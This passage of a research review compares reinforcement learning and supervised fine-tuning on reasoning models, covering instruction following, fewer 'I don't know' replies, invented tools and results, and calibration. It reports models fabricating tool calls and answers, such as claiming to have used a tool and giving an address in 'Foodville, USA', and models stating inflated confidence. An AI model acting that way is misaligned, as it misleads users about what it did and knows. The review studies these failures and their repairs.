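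Soft accuracy fell with every increase in the token limit, while hard accuracy changed less regularly. At 4,000 tokens, the model gained 3.9 points in mathematics, and its hard accuracy fell by the equivalent of one prompt. Doubling the limit again, to 8,000 tokens, lowered hard accuracy by another 2.6 points without improving mathematics further. Letting reasoning grow longer than the problems need may therefore weaken instruction following, even where the RL itself does little harm.

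### RL on models that already reason

The strongest evidence that reasoning RL need not damage instruction following comes from Tang and colleagues. They tested 11 publicly released models that various groups had made by applying RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, eight with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. The average IFEval score fell from 42.78% before RL to 42.56% after. Changes in individual models ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 6.5.

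The results differed slightly by model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 0.6 of a point on average, largely because one model gained 6.5. The three larger models lost 2.0, 2.0 and 3.1 points. Each loss could be due to chance on a benchmark of 541 prompts, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Even if the losses are real, they are much smaller than those Tang and colleagues found after SFT. Eight released models with SFT on mathematical reasoning averaged 52.7% on IFEval, compared with 71.3% for the assistants they came from, and eight coding models averaged 45.1%, compared with 75.0%.

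These SFT losses help explain why RL did so little. DeepSeek's distilled models had already been through SFT on long reasoning, so they had probably lost much of their instruction following before RL began. They also reasoned at length both before and after RL, so any loss caused by reasoning itself affected both measurements. The last column of the MathIF training results shows the same pattern. RL after SFT added about 10 points in mathematics on average, but hard accuracy moved by no more than 0.7 points on any model. Here too, the starting scores were low. That problem doesn't affect the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, who applied GRPO to an assistant. Its scores on tests of prior abilities, including IFEval, stayed nearly level.

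Whether a model seems to have become worse at following instructions can depend on the benchmark. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, one of the 11 RL models, scored 2.2 points higher than its parent on IFEval, but Fu and colleagues found that it scored 2.6 points lower on MathIF (14.5% against 17.1%). Each difference amounts to about a dozen prompts, so both may be chance. MathIF may also be more likely to reveal harm, because its problems elicit the long mathematical reasoning that RL had rewarded, whereas a typical IFEval prompt asks for a piece of writing.

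How a study scores responses matters even more. Li and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 30.9% on IFEval, and Tang and colleagues measured it at 58.8%, even though they used a stricter scoring rule. Tang and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens so that long responses could finish. Li and colleagues may have set a lower limit, or used a program that checked the reasoning along with the answer, and either could explain the gap. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checking the reasoning could lower scores considerably. Its six open reasoning models followed an instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer, and 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning. The 28-point gap between the two IFEval scores is larger than any loss from RL in these studies, so comparing scores from different papers can't show what RL did.

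### Abilities that do not need long reasoning

RL for reasoning can also weaken some abilities other than instruction following. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, using about 70,000 reasoning problems and no KL penalty. The model's score on LISA, which tests whether it can mark out the right object in a picture, fell from 65.13 to 57.58. Its score on a test of reading text in images fell by about one point. The other seven scores rose, including those for general image understanding and for answering blind people's questions about their photographs.

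The researchers' remedy, RECAP, mixes image-recognition and text-reading data back into training, much as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's. It also adjusts the weight of each training objective as it goes:

weight of objective k ∝ exp( (c + i) / 5 )

Here c is the objective's average loss over an earlier stretch of training divided by its average over the most recent stretch, so it exceeds 1 while the loss is still falling. The term i measures how much the loss fluctuates relative to its size. An objective that has levelled off gets less weight. For example, if the reward for correct formatting has settled (c = 1, i = 0) and the reward for correct answers still fluctuates (c = 1, i = 0.3), their weights are 0.97 and 1.03. This adjustment is small, and the table suggests that the replayed data was the main reason the model kept its old ability.

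| Training | LISA (marking out objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | MathVision (mathematics with pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.13 | 39.49 | 9.54 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 24.87 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 22.13 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 18.42 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 25.11 |

Replay with equal weights restored the LISA score to its old level but lowered the mathematics score somewhat, and RECAP recovered that loss. Adding a KL penalty to replay did not improve the LISA score further and lowered the mathematics score by 3.7 points. Phan and colleagues did not test the penalty without replay, so their results don't show whether it would have protected the model by itself. They also did not run an SFT-only version on the reasoning problems or test instruction following, so this is a before-and-after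 comparison.

Some of their results are relevant to how long a model should reason. When they rewarded a model for writing out its thinking even on object-marking tasks, that thinking shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen or fewer. On reasoning problems, the model trained with RECAP wrote about 27 words of thinking per question, compared with 67 for the model trained on reasoning data alone, and it scored slightly higher on all the mathematics benchmarks.

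## Invented answers and invented tools after reasoning training

The instruction-following tests in the previous section asked only for things the model could do. A good assistant also says when it can't meet a request, whether because a problem lacks a number needed to solve it, the model never learned the fact, or the task needs software the model can't reach. Researchers call a made-up fact or result a hallucination, and a reply such as "I don't know" an abstention or a refusal. This kind of refusal is different from declining a harmful request.

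Most reasoning training uses questions with known answers, so "I don't know" is never the right reply. Several studies from 2025 found that models abstain less after RL, but only some of these studies can show whether SFT would have done better.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer to a problem it can't solve. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.05 on average and a refusal earns 0. Guessing has a higher average reward than refusing, however small the chance of success.

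GRPO turns this difference into pressure against refusing. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the problem: two refusals, five wrong guesses and one lucky guess. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38 each. The six guesses average +0.13, while the refusals average −0.38. If all six guesses miss, which happens about 74% of the time when each has a 5% chance of being right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Refusals are therefore discouraged in about a quarter of cases and never reinforced. PPO has the same bias. If its second network correctly predicts an average score of 0.05, guesses have an average advantage of zero and every refusal has a negative one.

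Charging for wrong answers changes the sums. If a wrong answer costs c and a refusal still earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right loses 0.90 on average. In the group of eight, the lucky guess now gets +2.12, the refusals get +0.71 and the wrong guesses get −0.71.

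Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, describe a related way RL can get stuck. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, it always gets a reward of 0, so RL has nothing to reinforce and the answer doesn't change. This explains how a confident mistake can survive RL, but not why RL would create one.

SFT on reference answers also encourages guessing. Its training data contains no refusals either, and training makes an attempted answer more probable on every question. If this argument is right, both methods will make the model abstain less often, and the argument gives no reason to expect RL to do so more slowly.

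### Mathematics problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested RL on problems that can't be solved. They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with known answers, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to make the problems unanswerable. It could remove a necessary condition, make one vague, make one impossible, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question. In one of the examples they gave o3-mini, a runner's parents donate $10 for her first kilometre and double the donation for each further one. The original problem includes the length of the race, 5 kilometres, and the altered version omits it. They also allowed o3-mini to leave a problem unaltered if the change would look forced.

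Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's changes and judged about 87% of them sound. They agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a competition problem is unsolvable.

The researchers then applied PPO to four starting models: Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the assistants Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training ran for 200 steps on the original, solvable problems, with a small KL penalty. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, so the models had explicit permission to refuse. Three test sets measured refusals:

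- 600 word problems that people had labelled unanswerable (UMWP)
- 1,032 factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware)
- 246 of the altered competition problems, checked by people

Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets, by more than 80% in relative terms in the worst cases. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before RL and 8% after, a relative fall of 73%, or 22 percentage points. The models refused fairly seldom to begin with, between 0 and 20% of the time on average across the three sets, so a large relative fall can be a modest one in points. Still, after RL, three of the four models refused less than 10% of the time on every set, even though the prompt invited them to refuse.

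Song and colleagues did not train an SFT version, so they compared models only before and after RL. They found that RL on solvable problems removes most of what little abstention a model has.

### The repair and its cost

To remedy this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which a refusal earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table compares ordinary RL with RL on the mixed data, in percent. The last column averages five sets of solvable problems, from primary-school to olympiad level.

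| Starting model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Refusals, altered competition problems | Accuracy, solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

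The three larger models went from almost never refusing unanswerable questions to refusing most of them, and they lost between 2.0 and 3.6 points on solvable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed level on MATH-500 but fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Part of the loss may come from the roughly 13% of altered problems that were not properly unanswerable, since training rewarded the models for refusing those too.

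The repair barely worked on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This may be because RL can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and this model almost never wrote "I don't know" to a mathematics problem. But when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data, it learned to refuse about 90% of the time with no clear loss of accuracy. When they made up 50%, accuracy on solvable problems was about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 25% for Llama, compared with about 55% and 36% after training on solvable problems alone.

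Song and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics problems, so they take the jump in refusals of unanswerable factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That is possible, but their solvable test sets contained no ordinary factual questions. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many that it could answer, and these tests would not show it.

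### The same loss under supervised fine-tuning

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran the missing comparison on factual questions. They trained the same two assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either with SFT on the reference answers or with GRPO. Two versions of GRPO both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave −1 for a refusal and the other gave 0. They tested the models on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell below gives the average percentage of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. The declined share is the remainder after the first two.

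| Model and setting | Before training | SFT | RL, right or wrong | RL, three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 40.9 / 59.1 / 0.0 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
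| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

RL's usual advantage over SFT in limiting forgetting disappears here. The models declined to answer 8% to 16% of questions before training, and both SFT and RL with right-or-wrong rewards reduced that to 2% or less. Unlike most of the evidence on hallucination, this is a head-to-head comparison, but it can't show which method is worse because the models almost never declined after either one.

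The share of wrong answers was 8 to 12 points lower after RL than after SFT in every row, because RL taught the models to answer more questions correctly, while SFT without documents lowered accuracy. The RL model is therefore preferable for accuracy, but RL also removed abstention, so users who rely on "I don't know" as a warning would lose it with either method.

The three-valued reward restored abstention to well above its starting level. Accuracy without documents fell by only 1.1 points for Llama, though it fell by 4.1 for Qwen. Teaching refusals through SFT reduced accuracy more. In one version, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if none was right. Without documents, the resulting Llama model declined 46.6% of questions, about as many as under the three-valued reward, but answered only 19.9% correctly,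 compared with 31.0% under that reward. RL was therefore again the less damaging method once its reward distinguished refusals from mistakes.

A gentler form of SFT trained the model on its own written reasoning, using responses that ended in "I don't know" for questions it could not answer and correct responses for the rest. Llama then answered 31.7% correctly and declined 11.5%, close to where it started.

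### Tools that do not exist

Many assistants can use tools by writing the name of a function, such as a weather lookup, and its inputs. A program then runs the function and returns the result. A model that invents a tool or a tool's result misleads its user in the same way as a model that invents a fact.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measure this with a benchmark of 296 tools, each paired with requests that only that tool could satisfy. In one test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user wants a weather report. In both tests, the model should say that it lacks the right tool. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, and the researchers report that its verdicts mostly matched their own on a sample.

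Models failed this test before any reasoning training. When asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used one and gave an address in "Foodville, USA". It invented tools or results in 34.8% of cases when it had no tool, and failed in 54.7% of cases when it had an irrelevant one.

Yin and colleagues then trained this model with GRPO on synthetic tasks that required several tool calls, rewarding it when the final result was right. As the reward rose, so did both hallucination rates. Every task came with the tools needed to complete it, so training never included a case where the model should have stopped. Mathematics training is similar when every problem has an answer. But the missing cases can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also raised both rates as the model got better at mathematics.

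### RL with and without a reasoning step

To find out whether RL or reasoning caused the increase, Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training with the same data, reward and settings, but had the model call tools directly instead of writing out its reasoning before each call. The table also includes two attempts to repair the model trained with reasoning.

| Model | Fails with no tools (%) | Fails with an irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
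|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| RL with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| RL with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

RL without reasoning raised failures by 6.6 and 8.9 points, not much more than chance could produce on 296 requests. RL with reasoning raised them by 55.4 and 45.3 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied most closely to the reasoning step, not to RL in general.

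Their data only partly support that conclusion, because the two models did not learn equally well. RL raised the reward by 0.23 with reasoning and by 0.06 without it, so some of the extra damage may come simply from more learning. The increase in failures with no tools, divided by the gain in reward, is about 240 points per unit of reward with reasoning and 110 without. Reasoning still looks worse by that rough measure, but by a factor of two instead of eight. A stricter test would compare the two models when both had reached a reward of 0.28.

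A model trained to reason before each call will probably reason during the test as well, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the harm comes from RL's changes to the weights and how much from the reasoning written during the test. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt for reasoning models also told them to think before calling functions, while the prompt for non-reasoning models did not.

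The loss did not show up on the usual tests. After RL with reasoning, the model's score fell only from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 60.8% to 59.4% on ComplexBench, and it rose from 13.6% to 23.5% on a test of multi-turn tool use. A developer who checked only these scores would conclude that training had gone well, even though the model now almost always invented missing tools. The benchmarks of Shenfeld and colleagues include IFEval, but none of them tests whether a model admits that it lacks a tool, which limits what the founding studies can rule out.

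Telling the model not to use tools it did not have made little difference. DPO on pairs of honest and invented responses cut failures sharply, but it removed about half of the gain in reward, and both failure rates stayed well above the starting model's. Song and colleagues' fix reduced performance much less, possibly because they mixed unanswerable problems into RL from the start. The studies used different tasks and measures, so this explanation is only a guess.

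### Supervised fine-tuning and tool hallucination

Yin and colleagues did not run SFT on the same tool tasks. Their closest comparison is between released models, including two of DeepSeek's distilled models. The table gives the failure rates for each pair, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models | Difference within the pair | No tools (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on R1's reasoning | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
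| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on R1's reasoning | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking switched on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking switched on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking versions | Reasoning training | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking versions | Reasoning training | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
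| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking versions | Reasoning training | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The distilled models show that failures can rise about as steeply after SFT as after RL. With no tools, the distilled Qwen failed 74.3% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the model trained by RL with reasoning. The two models learned different material in different amounts, so these rates don't show that SFT is safer. The baselines are also imperfect. Yin and colleagues compare the distilled Llama with an assistant model, but DeepSeek started it from the pretrained model, so it may never have learned the assistant's habits in the first place.

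The two Qwen3 rows with a thinking switch best separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, because each model's weights are the same with thinking on or off. Thinking raised the failure rate in all four cases, by 20.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model with an irrelevant tool and by at most 4.1 points in the other three. Reasoning while answering can therefore cause some of the harm by itself. But all four increases are far smaller than the 55 points that RL with reasoning added, so what the model learned during RL probably mattered too.

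### Released models on factual questions

Outside researchers began looking for hallucination in reasoning models after developers reported it. OpenAI found in April 2025 that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. DeepSeek, however, reported that R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tried to explain the disagreement by grouping released models by how they were trained. They measured accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions.

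| Comparison model | Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT only | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
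| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |

Averaged over the two tests, the three models trained with RL alone lost 10.3 points, and the five trained with SFT alone (two of which the table omits) lost 3.3. The two models built on Qwen2.5-32B make the fairest comparison, because they share a starting point. The RL model lost 4.7 points on average, and the SFT model lost 1.7. This is one of the few results in which RL appears to have damaged knowledge more than SFT.

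This evidence is suggestive at best. Different groups trained the two 32-billion-parameter models on different data, and the comparison doesn't control for how much each model's reasoning improved. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer, so a lower score alone can't show that a model invents more. Yao and colleagues found that models with RL alone tended to get stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning, or gave a final answer that didn't follow from it. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect facts that the model still knows but fails to state. The researchers also found that the models' confidence matched their correctness less closely after either kind of training alone.

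All four models trained with SFT followed by RL gained accuracy on both tests. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the full sequence protects against hallucination, but three of the comparisons don't isolate the effect of training. They compared R1 with the finished assistant V3, one GLM model with an assistant, and Qwen3-32B with thinking on against the same model with thinking off.

Li and Ng reached the opposite conclusion about R1. They scored it on TruthfulQA, on a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and on HaluEval, where the model must pick which of two answers is factually correct.

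| Model | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval (%) | HalluQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

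R1 scored lower than V3 on all three tests, but OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o. The largest drops were in the small distilled models, which were trained to reason with SFT and no RL. Four of the six pairs in Li and Ng's main comparison include a distilled model, so most of their evidence that "RL" causes harm comes from models trained with SFT. The HaluEval scores are also questionable. Picking at random between two answers would score about 50%, but the distilled Qwen scored 11.6%, most likely because many of its responses did not contain a choice that the researchers could score.

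Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat the effect of SFT followed by RL as unsettled in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement over R1. SimpleQA asks for rarely mentioned facts, which a model can try to recall at length before answering. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and more reasoning may give a model more chances to settle on the wrong answer.

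Li and Ng's proposed remedy gives better evidence about RL than their comparison does. They applied GRPO to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B using 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with Wikipedia passages. A separate model checked each sentence of the reasoning against the passages. Training made the words of contradicted sentences less likely even when the final answer was right, and those of supported sentences more likely even when it was wrong. The model's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. There was no SFT version for comparison, but the result shows that RL can teach mathematics without increasing hallucination if the reward also checks facts.

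### Longer thinking without further training

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long models reasoned without changing their weights. They tested 14 released models on three sets of factual questions without access to outside information, and told nearly all of them to answer only when sure. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

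When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less thinking. On one question, for example, it first suggested that a researcher might have received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure". With long thinking, the wrong answer also appeared earlier in its reasoning, on average 17.2% of the way through, compared with 45.7% at the shortest setting.

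Longer thinking had the opposite effect on two models. On SimpleQA, Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by over 12 points. In about nine out of ten cases where one of these models stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than giving the right one. Extra thinking evidently leads some models to answer more often and others to decline more often, and the study did not vary the training that might explain the difference.

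## Calibration after training with right-or-wrong rewards

A model can warn a user by refusing to answer, or by answering and stating how sure it is, so that the user knows which answers to check. Stated confidence helps only if it matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on stated confidence and favours guessing over refusing, so there is reason to expect RL to leave models overconfident.

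### How researchers measure calibration

Some researchers ask the model for a number alongside its answer (stated confidence). Others compute a number from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote (token-based confidence). Either way, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compute

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

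Suppose that before RL a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 70% confidence, so its ECE is 0.10. After RL it answers 70% correctly and always states 95%, so its ECE is 0.25. The model has become better at the task but worse calibrated. ECE can also improve just because accuracy rises. If the model had stated 95% both before and after RL, its ECE would have fallen from 0.35 to 0.25, even though it had learned nothing about its own mistakes.

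The Brier score is the average of (q − z)², where q is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and accuracy, and in the first example it barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.27.

The area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5, so its confidence is correct on average but useless for deciding which answers to check.

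### Overconfidence in mathematics

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on American high-school competition problems before any further training. All had an ECE above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on DeepScaleR problems using GRPO, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO. Positive calibration error (PCE) is ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

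| Type of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | PCE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE improved for both token-based and stated confidence, and PCE worsened only for token-based confidence. PCE is hard to interpret here. Ma and colleagues define it as ECE with some terms left out, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet they report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248 after GRPO. They may have averaged over only the overconfident answers. The fall in AUC is stronger evidence of harm, and it left stated confidence close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But on three code-writing benchmarks, AUC rose after GRPO, for example from 0.634 to 0.693 on LiveCodeBench v5.

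A model can maximise a right-or-wrong reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer, but it earns just as much by spreading that probability over several correct answers. The reward therefore allows collapse onto one answer but doesn't require it, which weakens Ma and colleagues' argument that overconfidence is built into the reward.

### Why GRPO does not protect the ranking

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, looked for the cause in GRPO's update. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 DeepScaleR problems and measured AUC among answers to the same question. As accuracy rose, AUC fell steadily on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

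They measure confidence as s, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Their version of GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the push on each answer is proportional to its reward R minus the group's mean reward. For a group of G answers,

Σ (Rᵢ − mean reward) · sᵢ = (1/G) · Σ over pairs (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer contribute to the sum on the right-hand side, and each adds the gap t = s(right) − s(wrong). So, to a first approximation, GRPO increases the total of these gaps.

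Raising the total gap doesn't always raise AUC, because the total depends on the size of each gap, while AUC is the share of pairs in which the gap is positive. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 0.30 and 0.05, so the total is 0.35 and the AUC is 1. If training changes the gaps to 0.60 and −0.05, the total rises to 0.55 but the AUC falls to 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove the general point by multiplying every score by a large number, which improves the total without limit and leaves the ranking unchanged.

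The proof shows that GRPO is not guaranteed to improve AUC, but it does not show that GRPO must lower it. Wang and colleagues attribute the actual drop to GRPO overfitting easy problems, which makes the model more confident in both right and wrong answers.

Their remedy, CAPO, replaces the plain gap with a logistic loss:

loss = log( 1 + e^(−t/τ) )

CAPO weights each pair of right and wrong answers in proportion to 1 / (1 + e^(t/τ)), where t is the right answer's lead over the wrong one. With τ = 0.5, the value used for the larger model, a pair gets a weight of 0.73 if the wrong answer leads by 0.5 and 0.27 if the right answer leads by 0.5. Plain GRPO gives both pairs the same weight. On the 2025 AIME problems, the larger model reached an AUC of 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO, and the smaller model reached 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy was comparable to or better than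 GRPO's.

CAPO also needs a filter to train stably. The filter skips right answers that were very improbable under the starting model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that were very probable under it, which may be near misses. Without the filter, accuracy stalled or fell.

### Outside the training domain

Training on mathematics could also make a model overconfident about history. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by training models on either mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Lee and Lee (2026) ran similar experiments in *RL-ARC*. Both teams asked the models to state their confidence. The table compares each model before and after RL.

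| Study | Starting model | Trained on | ECE, training domain | ECE, other domains | Accuracy, other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 53.3 → 53.9 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 47.8 → 52.5 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 47.8 → 50.8 |
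| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 62.8 → 65.5 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 43.5 → 47.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.54 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.60 | 45.4 → 39.5 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 51.4 → 47.2 |
| Lee and Lee | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 46.0 → 40.5 |

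In the training domain, ECE fell for seven of the eight models because accuracy rose closer to confidence. Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA gained 23 points of accuracy, but its ECE fell by only 0.16. If its confidence had stayed the same, ECE would have fallen by about 0.23, so its average confidence must have risen by about 7 points, to nearly 100%.

In other domains, ECE rose for seven of the eight models. Damani and colleagues report increases of 0 to 0.06, though they describe the worsening as substantial. The three large increases, between 0.09 and 0.14, all come from Lee and Lee, and accuracy also fell by 4 to 6 points in each case. Falling accuracy accounts for roughly 30% to 60% of those three increases, because an overconfident model that gets more questions wrong has a higher ECE even if its confidence stays the same. The rest reflects higher stated confidence.

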